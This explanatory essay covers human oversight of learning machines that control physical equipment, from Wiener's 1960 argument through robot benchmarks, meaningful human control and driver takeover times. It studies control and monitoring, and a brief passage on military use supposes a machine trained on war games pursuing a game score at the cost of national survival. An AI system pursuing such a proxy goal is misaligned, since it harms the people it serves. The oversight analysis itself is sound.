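# Keeping learning machines that act on the physical world within the pace of human oversight

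## Learning machines in the physical world and the people who oversee them

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and directly controls physical equipment. Examples include aircraft autopilots, infusion pumps, factory robots, power grids and cars with driver assistance. Engineers have built such systems for decades, and for most of that time people wrote the software's rules by hand. Many systems now contain a learning component, a part of the software whose behaviour comes from data. Developers supply examples or let the software practise, and an optimisation procedure adjusts its internal numbers until the outputs are good enough. Developers do not write the resulting rule themselves, and often nobody could state it.

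Human oversight is people's ability to follow what a learning machine does, judge it, and correct or stop it soon enough to make a difference. The main difficulty is timing. A machine can act many times before a person can notice that something is wrong, and its developers can change it faster than its operators can learn how the new version behaves. One response, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener put forward in 1960, is that machines should run no faster than people can understand and stop them. Whether this holds for a given machine depends on how it works and what the people around it are supposed to do.

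### One loop in a warehouse

A driverless vehicle that carries pallets uses a laser scanner and a camera to measure what lies ahead. Software estimates the situation from these measurements (a rack on the left, something upright and moving on the right, six metres off) and computes a speed and a steering angle. Motors and brakes, which engineers call actuators, carry out the command. The vehicle moves, so the scanner takes its next reading from a new position, and the software computes again. This repeating cycle of measurement, computation and action is called the control loop.

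Because the circuit is closed, a mistake affects what happens next. If the software classifies a crouching worker as a box, the vehicle keeps its speed and takes its next measurement from closer to the worker. Unlike a wrong sentence on a screen, which has no effect until somebody acts on it, a wrong motor command may have moved a tonne of steel before anybody opens the log.

A learning component can sit at several points in this loop. In the warehouse vehicle, it might only label camera images, with hand-written rules doing the rest. It might also choose the route or produce the motor commands. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes robot software with two learning components, a reasoning model that makes detailed plans and a "vision-language-action" model that converts images and instructions into motor control. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) at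 the AI company Anthropic gave language models a range of robot bodies, including a real four-legged one, and varied the level of command from direct motor control to more abstract instructions. The level matters for oversight because a person can read a plan before the robot moves but can't review a stream of motor commands in the same way.

Some learning components are fixed at release, so the software in use is the same software their makers tested. Its accuracy can still fall as the warehouse changes, which engineers call drift. Other components keep learning in service, adjusting to the loads, floors and people they encounter. After some weeks they may behave differently from the versions that were tested, in ways that nobody has examined.

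### General-purpose models at the controls

Most industrial robots repeat one task. Two results from November 2026 show how far, and how unevenly, software that can take on many tasks has spread into industrial robotics.

In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model on 10 November. DeepMind and the robot maker Apptronik had tried it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 picked metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle required. It succeeded 96% of the time in what DeepMind describes as a pilot. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the models had improved greatly with a few weeks of additional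 training and lost very little performance when moved into the factory. Another model, Google's general language model Gemini 4 Argon, already does part of the oversight by supervising the robot's decisions.

People have to handle the missing 4%. If the figure counts single brackets, a robot that places 500 in a shift leaves about 20 for somebody to find and put right. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a DeepMind director, said closing this gap will be difficult. Parada adds that developers must choose between the highest accuracy in specific situations and the ability to do a broad range of tasks. A buyer who wants a versatile robot should therefore expect it to need some human attention.

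The other result comes from a simulation. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave nine language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. None of the nine is a specialised robot controller. Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the language model writes and runs code that directs the robot, while a separate controller keeps it balanced. Each model practised each of ten household and light industrial tasks five times, then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

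OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra had a perfect score at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart delivered by a conveyor. All nine models walked the robot to its goal every time without disturbing a package. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Laurente-Ticong reports that in a separate trial with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although their instructions warned that it was fragile.

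The practice rounds also make it harder to distinguish fixed from continuing learning. Only the notes and code a model wrote during practice carried over into the scored scenes, but they were enough for experience to shape its later behaviour without retraining. An operator who asks only whether the supplier has retrained the model could miss such a change.

Robots still fail at longer jobs. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* covers Robots' Last Exam, a test whose first results appeared on 28 November. The test uses complete workflows, such as preparing a drink from start to finish, and none of nine models completed any of the 16 when controlling a simulated robot body. With free-floating grippers instead of a body, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five, and on short, separate tasks with a prepared starting position it completed 46 of 80. An early slip can make every later step impossible,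 which is one reason why success at single movements doesn't reliably predict success at a whole job. This unevenness makes oversight harder, because someone who watches a robot cross a room flawlessly fifty times learns almost nothing about how it will handle a plate.

### Three clocks

Three processes run at different speeds around any such machine, and most disputes about pace concern the gaps between them.

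Each cycle of the control loop takes milliseconds to seconds. If the warehouse vehicle travels at 2 metres per second and completes its loop 20 times a second, it covers 10 centimetres per cycle.

People take seconds to hours to respond. A worker beside the emergency button may need a second or two, a remote operator busy with another vehicle perhaps half a minute, and a technician who has to drive to the site most of an afternoon. Even in five seconds, the vehicle travels 10 metres and completes 100 cycles.

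Developers take days to months to collect data, retrain the component, test it and release a new version. Between two monthly updates, a vehicle in continuous service would complete about 52 million control cycles with the same learned behaviour. The next update may then change that behaviour overnight in every vehicle in the fleet.

The update cycle is getting shorter. The few weeks of training before the Mercedes-Benz trial was within the usual range, but in July Google DeepMind (2026) introduced a model that runs on the robot and can adapt to a new body with a few hours of data. Collecting data is only part of an update, and the testing that should follow does not automatically get shorter.

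General-purpose models are currently often slow at controlling robots. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model that led the humanoid test, has to pause for seconds before its next movement, which rules it out for most robot work. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which adds delay. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, on the company's planning model, treats sub-second latency as a requirement for operating robots safely in the real world. A machine can therefore be too slow for safety as well as too fast, because one that reacts late to a person stepping into its path is dangerous even under patient supervision.

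A pause of several seconds gives a bystander a chance to step in, but nobody designed it for that, and it can disappear without a new model. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra directed physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. The experimenters then added tools that let the model adjust movement speeds and send several commands without waiting for a further response each time. It succeeded in all 10 attempts, and the median time fell to 4 minutes. The improvement is desirable, but it also removed some of the gaps between commands in which a person could have objected. A company that had relied on those gaps would need another safeguard to replace them.

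### Approving, supervising and reviewing

People can hold three positions relative to a machine's control loop. An approver, the "human in the loop", has to agree before the machine acts. For example, a vehicle halts at each crossing until someone in the control room releases it. A supervisor watches the machine run and can stop it, which engineers call being "on the loop". A reviewer works "after the loop", examining logs, complaints or accident reports and changing what happens next time.

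Requiring approval makes a machine wait for a person before it acts, but this protects people only if the approver judges the proposed action. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that some systems include a person merely to check a box. The person confirms a decision the computer has already made, and the designers made no provision for a different answer.

Supervision lets the control loop run at its own speed, but it works only if the supervisor understands what the system is doing and can intervene before harm occurs. Manheim and Homewood give a car's fuel injection as a case where supervision is hopeless, because the injector works too quickly for anyone to follow. Engineers instead set strict limits in advance and have software enforce them, which works because the injector is a narrow and well-understood device. Many systems combine such limits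 with a human supervisor. Autopilots have permitted altitudes, speeds and weather conditions, infusion pumps have dose ranges, and industrial robots have safety cages. Human error, miscommunication and fatigue from too many alerts still cause failures in all of these systems.

Review after the fact can take as long as it needs, so it suits reversible harm, such as a fraudulent payment that a bank discovers soon enough to reverse. When the harm is permanent, as with a crushed foot, review can still help prevent the next injury, warn other firms and give managers a reason to take care beforehand, but only if it detects the failure.

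Manheim and Homewood also distinguish control from oversight, two terms that policy documents tend to mix. Control, in their usage, is operational and takes place before or during the machine's operation. Examples are a speed limit in the software and a hand on the stop button. Oversight either consists of policy and governance or takes place after the event, and it works mostly by detecting failures, repairing them or creating incentives to avoid them. Oversight that is meant to prevent harm always needs some control to act through. For example, an alarm that reports an anomaly can prevent harm only if someone who hears it is able to slow or stop the machine.

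The distinction between oversight and control is not always clear. Manheim and Homewood's category of "active oversight" includes people who monitor a system in real time, which would count as control by the timing test alone. They treat the monitoring as oversight and any intervention it triggers as control. The distinction also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. An inspector at the end of an automated production line oversees the line if the two are considered separate, but is part of the control of a larger system if they are considered one. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management but want it written down, along with an explanation of how the arrangement is supposed to work.

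Human oversight, in the ordinary broad sense, includes both the ability to follow what a machine is doing and the power to stop it. Distinguishing the two is still useful for spotting a common weakness. A company may have audits, a safety committee and dashboards, but employ nobody who can halt a vehicle within the five seconds that matter.

How much of either a machine needs depends on the risk, meaning how likely a given harm is and how severe it would be. That need can change during the system's life cycle, which runs from first concept through design, testing, operation and modification to retirement. For example, a supervisor may be able to stop any of six vehicles in time when they run at night through empty aisles, but not when the company runs forty of them by day with the same software.

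## The argument that a machine should not outrun its overseers

Norbert Wiener, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the printed version of a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959, he argued that people need time to step in and change a machine's course. He objected to the popular reassurance that people can do this whenever they like because machines can do only what people have put into them.

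Wiener granted that people might eventually understand every part of a machine's behaviour, but they might need longer than the machine takes to finish its task, perhaps years longer. Machines were already much faster than people over a limited range of work, so even one with no great intelligence could finish before anybody understood how it was doing the job. Criticism would then come too late to prevent anything. He concluded that, to avoid disaster, people's understanding of their machines should develop *pari passu*, or in step, with the machines' performance.

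Wiener argued that learning made the problem worse, and he gave IBM's work on checkers as an example. A learning program scores each possible move by weighted factors, such as the pieces it gains and the mobility it leaves, and adjusts the weights based on games won and lost. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could outplay the person who had programmed it. That person had chosen the factors but no longer had a working grasp of how the program arrived at its moves. Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, was less worried. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he called one of Wiener's earlier papers level-headed and Wiener's later concern with the dangers of automation an obsession.

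### Why a stop button is not enough

Wiener's examples show that people can intervene too late for different reasons. A driver who sees a wall ahead and has a working brake may still hit the wall before he can react. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and cannot stop it, and only his master's return saves him from drowning. Wiener remarks that the boy might have drowned first if he had had to search his master's library for the right spell. The owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output can halt production on any day, but he goes bankrupt because he realizes he should have stopped six months earlier only after unsaleable bottles have piled up.

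The factory's supervisors are slow to learn that nobody wants the bottles, even though the factory itself runs slowly enough to watch. A quicker stop button would not shorten that delay. Wiener compared this kind of helplessness to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles and motor nerves may be sound but the patient cannot stand up because they cannot sense where their limbs are. A supervisor who has a stop button but no timely information about the machine is in much the same state, because they do not know when to press it.

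### The argument in steps

Wiener asked for understanding to keep up with machines, which is not quite the same as asking machines to wait for understanding. The stronger demand needs some premises that he left unstated:

1. Within its range of tasks, the machine acts faster than people can understand what it is doing.
2. Some of its actions can cause serious harm that nobody can undo.
3. People can prevent a harm only if they find out that they must act, and do act, before it happens.
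4. People cannot speed up their own understanding enough to match the machine.
5. Nothing else prevents these harms as well as a person who has time to intervene.
6. Preventing these harms is worth what it costs in speed.

Therefore the machine should run no faster than people can understand and stop it.

The third premise is close to true by definition, and the sixth is a value judgement, although the costs it refers to are matters of fact. The other four are empirical and hold for some machines but not others. A controller that issues 20 motor commands a second clearly outpaces human understanding, while a robot that pauses for several seconds before each movement may not. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a current form of the problem among software agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. It uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which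 agents produce more activity than people can review, and warns that this can happen unnoticed long before anything fails.

The fifth premise, that nothing else protects as well as a person with time to intervene, is the easiest to doubt. Wiener himself suggested an alternative that doesn't limit a machine's speed, which is to check its purpose before starting it. He wrote that if a machine's action is so fast and irrevocable that nobody can interfere once it has started, its users had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

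### Control without a hand on the brake

Philosophers have since worked out what it might mean to exercise control in advance. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the political debate over weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, defined it in a way that also covers civilian machines such as self-driving cars. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, because a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has no meaningful control.

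Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. If those reasons or facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently. A run of correct results does not show that a system meets this condition. They describe an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so a husky in the snow would have been classified as a wolf.

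The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overrates the weapon, nobody satisfies the condition.

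Neither condition requires anyone to steer at the critical moment. Modern aircraft carry collision avoidance systems that swerve away from other traffic. In a split-second emergency, pilots defer to the system by default, though they can override it. Much of the pilot's responsibility is to check beforehand that the equipment will allow a safe response, and designers, inspectors and mechanics also bear some responsibility. Control can also come from the surroundings. A driverless car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if road planners give it a separate lane.

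This account retains Wiener's demand that somebody understand the machine, but allows the understanding to come before the action. It gives less guidance on how much understanding is enough. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that the framework deliberately leaves open whether a responsible person needs expert knowledge of a system's inner logic or only needs to know how it usually behaves. The relevant reasons may also fail to favour any single action, and it is then unclear what the system should track. Kozlovski adds that naming a safety driver as the responsible person does not satisfy tracing unless the driver has the right training and the system makes it feasible to act on that responsibility. The time available to intervene therefore still matters wherever a design relies on somebody to do so in the moment.

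Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, observe that the window for effective intervention in a car or an industrial robot is often a few seconds or even milliseconds. They suggest that designers may need to reduce the speed or scope of a system's autonomous decisions to match what its supervisors can manage. The suggestion is one tentative sentence in a long survey chapter, and Liu and Xu immediately add that following it would reduce the technology's value. They offer no way to calculate the right speed and do not test the idea.

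Even so, separating speed from scope is useful. A pallet vehicle that slows from 2 metres per second to half a metre per second covers 2.5 metres instead of 10 while a supervisor takes five seconds to respond. Alternatively, it could keep its full speed but drive only in aisles closed to people. This narrower scope removes most of the irreversible harm, so supervisors have less need to keep up. But Liu and Xu warn that if designers draw the limits too tightly, people will repeatedly have to take over, which tires them and wastes the machine's efficiency.

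### Eye surgery and emergency braking

Some machines are valuable because they do what people are too slow or unsteady to do. *Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, gives the example of a learning robot for eye surgery. It suggests that because the surgeon's awareness and capacity for decisions are limited, it may be safer to take the surgeon out of the real-time loop and rely on continuous oversight and periodic reviews of patient outcomes. The chapter gives this as an illustration, without trial results, but the physical difficulty is real. According to *Evaluation of (Shared) Autonomy in Robot‐Assisted Vitreoretinal Surgery Using a Surgical Model*, a surgeon's hand trembles by about 100 micrometres on average, and some of the retinal vessels that surgeons try to enter are thinner than that.

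A need for precision does not by itself justify removing the surgeon. *Development of Teleoperated Robotic System for Remote Intraocular Microsurgery* reports that surgeons operating a robot remotely succeeded at the first attempt in 26 of 27 injections under the retina, compared with 13 of 24 by hand. When further attempts were counted, the difference in success was no longer statistically significant. Lai, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *High-Precision Surgical Robotic System for Intraocular Procedures*, automated cataract lens extraction with a robot that positioned its tool tip to within about 0.05 millimetres, but kept real-time supervision. Surgical practice is similarly cautious, and *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial surgical robots at level 0, meaning no autonomy.

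A stronger case for letting machines outrun their overseers is that some tasks require them to act faster than a person can. *A novel scale for anxiety-related fixation instability during laser in situ keratomileusis* describes a laser for correcting eyesight whose tracker has a delay as short as 2.5 milliseconds and confirms the eye's position with a fresh image before releasing a pulse. No surgeon could approve pulses at that rate, and the eye might well move while the laser waited. An automatic emergency brake in a car would likewise be useless if it waited for the driver, since Wiener's driver cannot react before hitting the wall.

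In these cases a fast mechanism protects better than a person with time to intervene, so the argument fails as a universal rule. People still exercise control, but mostly beforehand. The surgeon chooses the treatment, and engineers decide when the laser must not fire. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) lists such "anticipatory" oversight alongside real-time monitoring and periodic review. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes how it would work for software agents. A person sets rules, limits and the conditions under which the agent must call for help, then inspects the results and revises the rules. The paper draws on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of how people supervise automated physical systems by planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. As automation increases, monitoring becomes harder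 to do well, and more depends on planning, teaching and learning. The paper presents advance rules as a complement to intervention, since the rules specify when a person must step in.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, proposes that an accountable person authorise a class of fast actions in advance, limited to those the organisation can reverse within a tolerable time. That suits computer networks, where staff can reconnect a machine that the software cut off by mistake. It suits the physical world less well, because some physical actions can't be reversed. A car that brakes for a shadow can usually drive on, though the car behind may hit it, but a laser pulse removes tissue permanently. Permission for the laser to act at full speed therefore has to rest on test evidence that the mechanism does better than a person would. Such evidence is feasible for simple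 automatic safeguards, such as a tracker that checks one quantity, but much harder to get for a learning component that decides where to cut.

### Contests that the slower side loses

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that waiting for human decisions gives faster opponents an advantage. Military planners describe action as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. AI can make the first two steps almost instant, but the cycle still runs at human speed if a person decides, and an opponent who lets the machine decide will be faster by orders of magnitude. The piece's evidence comes from computer security, where one industry tracker found that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first observed exploitation fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. If repairs must wait for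 a reviewer, that delay alone may give an attacker enough time to exploit the flaw. The piece does not argue for autonomy in general, and it treats lethal decisions as a harder matter.

Part of the reply is that much network defence consists of reversible steps, such as isolating a computer, which people can authorise in advance. For weapons, Wiener argued in 1960 that a machine cannot learn to fight a nuclear war from real ones, because enough wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Speed helps a side only if its machine pursues the right goal, and it leaves people less time to notice when the machine is pursuing the wrong one.

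The advantage also depends on being faster than the other side, so if both sides remove their human decision-makers, neither is ahead and both have less control. This favours agreed limits over a race, though an agreement does little if nobody can verify it. Without an agreement, the side that waits for a human decision is at a disadvantage. The delay may be fatal when a missile is incoming, and a narrow defensive response to a missile is more like emergency braking than like choosing whom to attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view that a person must always approve each attack shortly beforehand, but they also doubt that existing military procedures give commanders enough understanding of autonomous weapons to satisfy the tracing condition.

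None of this gives much reason to speed up a pallet vehicle. A firm that slows its vehicles may lose business to a competitor that does not, but a regulator can impose the same limit on both.

### Supervisors in name only

The Cipher Brief also questions what the person in the loop contributes. If reviewers redo the machine's work, the machine saves little, and if they don't, it is unclear what they add. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 documents, including laws, bills and official guidance, on how people should oversee public-sector algorithms such as those that score criminal defendants for risk. Most of the research it reviews suggests that people cannot do what these policies require. Police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several US jurisdictions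 overruled their algorithms, but frequently to detain people the algorithms had recommended releasing. Explanations of an algorithm's output, a common remedy, can increase people's trust in the algorithm even when it is wrong.

Green argues that such policies also do harm. The promise of a human check makes officials comfortable adopting a poor algorithm, and the person doing the checking takes the blame when the algorithm fails. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the investigators.

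These are desk decisions, and the overseer often has minutes or days to make them. Someone who sees a vehicle heading for a worker has an easier judgement to make but far less time, so Green's findings do not transfer directly. Oversight may still fail for the same reason in both settings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing a capable system wears down the skill and familiarity a person needs in the rare cases where intervention is critical, apart from any lapses of attention.

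A weakness of the argument about pace is that slowing a machine gives people time to intervene without ensuring that they can. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats time as one of four conditions for a real review. The reviewer also needs good enough information to judge by, permission to step in, and a way to change the result. Slowing the machine provides only the time, so a company could halve the speed of its vehicles, appoint a supervisor, and accept all the drawbacks of slowness for very little safety.

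But Wiener asked for understanding, and a supervisor who approves without understanding does not meet that requirement. Green's criticism is therefore a reason to test oversight before relying on it. Green would have agencies publish a written justification for each algorithm, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and wait for public approval before using the algorithm. For a physical machine, the equivalent evidence would come from trials that test whether ordinary supervisors catch realistic faults when the machine runs at its intended speed.

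### The narrower conclusion

A machine that can cause serious, irreversible harm should run no faster than people can understand and stop it, unless those responsible can show that a tested protection works at least as well or that waiting would cause more harm than it prevents. Applying this limit to every machine would be too broad, since it would forbid the laser's tracker and the automatic brake. The permitted speed should depend on how well actual supervisors perform. If they cannot prevent the harm at any workable speed, and no other protection is good enough, the operator has to give the machine a narrower task or do without the machine.

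Whoever wants a machine to act faster than people can oversee it must show that this is safe, much as Wiener put the burden of proof on the users of machines too fast to interrupt. The maker of an eye laser can do this by measuring a single, well-defined function, but the maker of a pallet vehicle that relies on a learned classifier to recognise crouching workers has more to prove. Until then, the vehicle should go slowly around people or stay out of their aisles.

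## How long one human intervention takes, and how fast the machine may therefore go

A supervisor can stop a machine in time only if intervention time is shorter than time to harm. Intervention time runs from the first sign of trouble until a person's action has taken physical effect. Time to harm runs from the same moment until it is too late to prevent the damage. Engineers who can measure intervention time and estimate time to harm can work out a speed limit for the machine.

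### The steps of an intervention

Suppose the pallet vehicle is heading for a crouching worker while a supervisor in the control room watches its camera picture. The supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, and then understand that the shape on the screen is a person and that the vehicle isn't slowing down. They must decide whether to stop the vehicle or steer it away, and press the button. After that the machine itself needs time, because the signal has to cross the network and the brakes have to bring a tonne of steel to rest. The intervention time T is the sum of these steps:

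T = noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + machine response

The intervention succeeds only if the time it takes, T, is shorter than the time to harm, H. People often start to move before they have fully understood the situation, so the steps can overlap, and adding up their durations gives a slightly cautious estimate of T.

The designer should require a high percentile of T, not just its average, to be shorter than H, because a supervisor whose average is just below H will still be late in a large share of cases. The 99th percentile, for example, is the time that 99 out of 100 interventions stay within. Even this may not be strict enough. If a machine needs intervention once a day, a one in a hundred chance of being late means three or four late interventions a year, which is tolerable if the result is a dented pallet but not if it is a crushed foot. H also varies, so the comparison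 should use the shortest time to harm that the machine is realistically likely to produce.

Trials should time the intervention as a whole. Adding the 99th percentile of each step usually overstates the total, because the person who is slowest to notice is rarely also the slowest to decide and act.

Timing the steps separately is still useful for choosing a remedy. A louder alarm, for example, shortens only the noticing step. *AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses the acting step for robots that travel on pavements. A person who takes over such a robot with a joystick has to steer at the same rate as its own controller, which is tiring. Ma and colleagues instead let people type an instruction, draw a path on the video picture or indicate a speed and direction, and left the detailed steering to the robot. Under similar conditions, the frequency of takeovers fell by more than 44%. But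 Ma and colleagues concede that spoken or written guidance is too coarse for rapid, safety-critical corrections, so typing "go left" would not help prevent a collision two seconds away.

### Why some processes take hours and others milliseconds

Time to harm is roughly the remaining margin divided by the rate at which the process uses it up. If a storage tank has 200 cubic metres of free space and gains 50 cubic metres an hour, it overflows after four hours, which gives an operator time to check the gauge, phone a colleague and walk to the valve. A robot's tool moving at 1 metre per second towards a hand 5 centimetres away reaches it in 50 milliseconds, before any supervisor can react.

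Much of this difference comes from inertia, the resistance of a mass to changes in its motion. *Physics, Cyber-systems & Machine Learning*, by Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues, compares the speed of physical equipment with that of the computers controlling it. Mechanical parts typically take milliseconds to seconds to respond, and a large tanker takes minutes to change direction. A controller reads its sensors between 1 and 500 times a second, usually ten to a hundred times faster than the machinery can respond. Heavy equipment barely moves during a very short disturbance, so a controller can fail and recover without visibly affecting the machine. Large volumes of liquid or heat delay change in a similar way.

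But inertia also slows the machine's response to an intervention, so it helps supervisors only if they see signs of trouble early enough. A tanker that is slow to leave its course is equally slow to return to it, and an officer who first sees the rocks from a short distance away has no time to avoid them.

### Taking back control of a car

The best evidence on human intervention times comes from conditionally automated cars, which drive themselves under certain conditions. The driver may do something else, such as watch a video, but has to take over when the car signals. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how long drivers need to take over and how much time the car should allow.

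The review defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually detect that input when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. Some studies measure only until the driver's hands return to the wheel. The review excludes them because that time hardly changes between traffic situations, probably because the movement is largely a reflex. Since the movement takes about as long in dense traffic as on an empty road, it can't include much judgement of the traffic.

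Even a conscious input doesn't prove that the driver has understood the situation. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, which the review covers, drivers who had 7 seconds before the car reached its limit made their first input after 2.89 seconds on average, but they still had poor awareness of what was happening around them. A driver may well brake before looking in the mirror, which is dangerous if a lorry is close behind.

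Takeover times vary widely. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72. Records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers gave an average of 1.14 seconds. This difference is a reason not to apply simulator results directly to the road, though it doesn't show that simulators make people slower, because the drivers and situations also differed.

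Response times are also skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading in light traffic took 4.33 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for skewed data, about one driver in 20 would need more than 7.8 seconds and one in 100 more than 10. A car designed around the average would give these drivers too little time, even though they are following the rules.

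The review lists 23 factors that affect takeover time, and traffic is an important one. In a study by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic, while a phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level. Tasks that demand more thought generally add more time. Warnings that people can feel as well as see help somewhat. In another study, drivers watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual warning and 1.88 when the car added vibration. Older drivers were slower in some experiments but not in others. The factors interact, so a designer cannot predict takeover time by adding up their separate effects.

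Drivers also tend to take over more slowly when they have more time. A slow takeover may therefore be a good one, in which the driver looked around before steering. A short takeover time doesn't prove that the warning system is good, because the driver may have swerved in panic.

In the experiments that Liang and colleagues compare, the recommended time for the car to allow the driver ranges from 5 to 15 seconds. Researchers often use 7 seconds, but some evidence suggests that this is too short for many drivers. Across the studies with usable figures, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds, and the recommended allowance averaged 6 seconds more than that. Most of the allowance is therefore for the period after the first input, when the driver still has to finish a manoeuvre and steady the car.

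Giving drivers much more time is not always better, because they may take a request that comes long before any visible problem for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a suitable buffer. The idea is sensible but largely untested, since their curve relating time to outcomes is qualitative and they describe camera-based measures of attention as still emerging. Underestimating the time needed would also do the most harm to the slow drivers the method is meant to help.

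All of these times start when the car issues a takeover request. If the car doesn't detect a problem, the driver has to notice it unprompted, which may take far longer or never happen, as in the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Intervention time therefore includes the time taken to notice the problem and the car's braking time, as well as takeover time.

### From response time to speed

A vehicle that meets a stationary obstacle has to fit two distances into the stretch of road it can see. It first travels at full speed until the brakes take effect, and then slows to a stop. If v is its speed, t the time before the brakes take effect, a the braking deceleration and d the distance at which the obstacle becomes recognisable, the highest safe speed satisfies

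v·t + v²/(2a) = d

Solving for the speed gives

v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2ad)

The results below assume a view of 60 metres and braking at 5 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop on a dry road.

| Time before braking | Highest speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s (automatic) | 85 km/h | 5 m | 55 m |
| 3 s | 49 km/h | 41 m | 19 m |
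| 5 s | 36 km/h | 50 m | 10 m |
| 10 s | 20 km/h | 57 m | 3 m |

With a five-second human response, the vehicle travels five-sixths of its viewing distance before it begins to slow, so better brakes hardly help. Doubling the deceleration to 10 metres per second squared raises the permitted speed only from 36 to 39 km/h. With the 0.2-second automatic response, the same change raises it from 85 to 118 km/h. A company that relies on a human response should therefore spend its money on earlier warnings or a longer viewing distance before it buys stronger brakes.

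A speed limit based on the average takeover time would be too high for slower drivers. If the company used the average of 2.72 seconds, it would permit about 52 km/h. At that speed, a driver who needs 5 seconds would cover 72 metres before braking, so the car would hit an obstacle 60 metres away without slowing down.

The 60 metres and the braking rate match those in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane-keeping systems. These steer a car and control its speed on motorway-like roads without pedestrians or cyclists. For a top speed of 80 km/h, the car must recognise objects at least 60 metres ahead, assuming it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Braking from 80 km/h takes about 49 metres, and the car covers the remaining 11 in about half a second. The required ranges for higher speeds, up to 150 metres at 130 km/h, also leave only about half a second. That is enough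 time for a computer to react but not for a driver who has been reading, so the regulation requires the car to handle emergencies itself.

It sets a similarly short time for another vehicle that cuts in. If that vehicle is moving 10 metres per second slower than the car and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the car must avoid a collision whenever more than about 1.2 seconds remain before contact. Those 1.2 seconds are the time allowed for hard braking plus 0.35 seconds.

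For a learning component, d is often the difficult quantity to determine. A camera may show an object clearly at 60 metres while the software recognises it as an obstacle only at 30. With the 0.2-second response, the permitted speed then falls from 85 to 59 km/h. The United Nations text sensibly defines detection range as the distance at which the system can reliably recognise a target, allowing for wear over the vehicle's life. Its table assumes a good road surface, and the car must slow down if the road is slippery or its sensors have a shorter range than usual.

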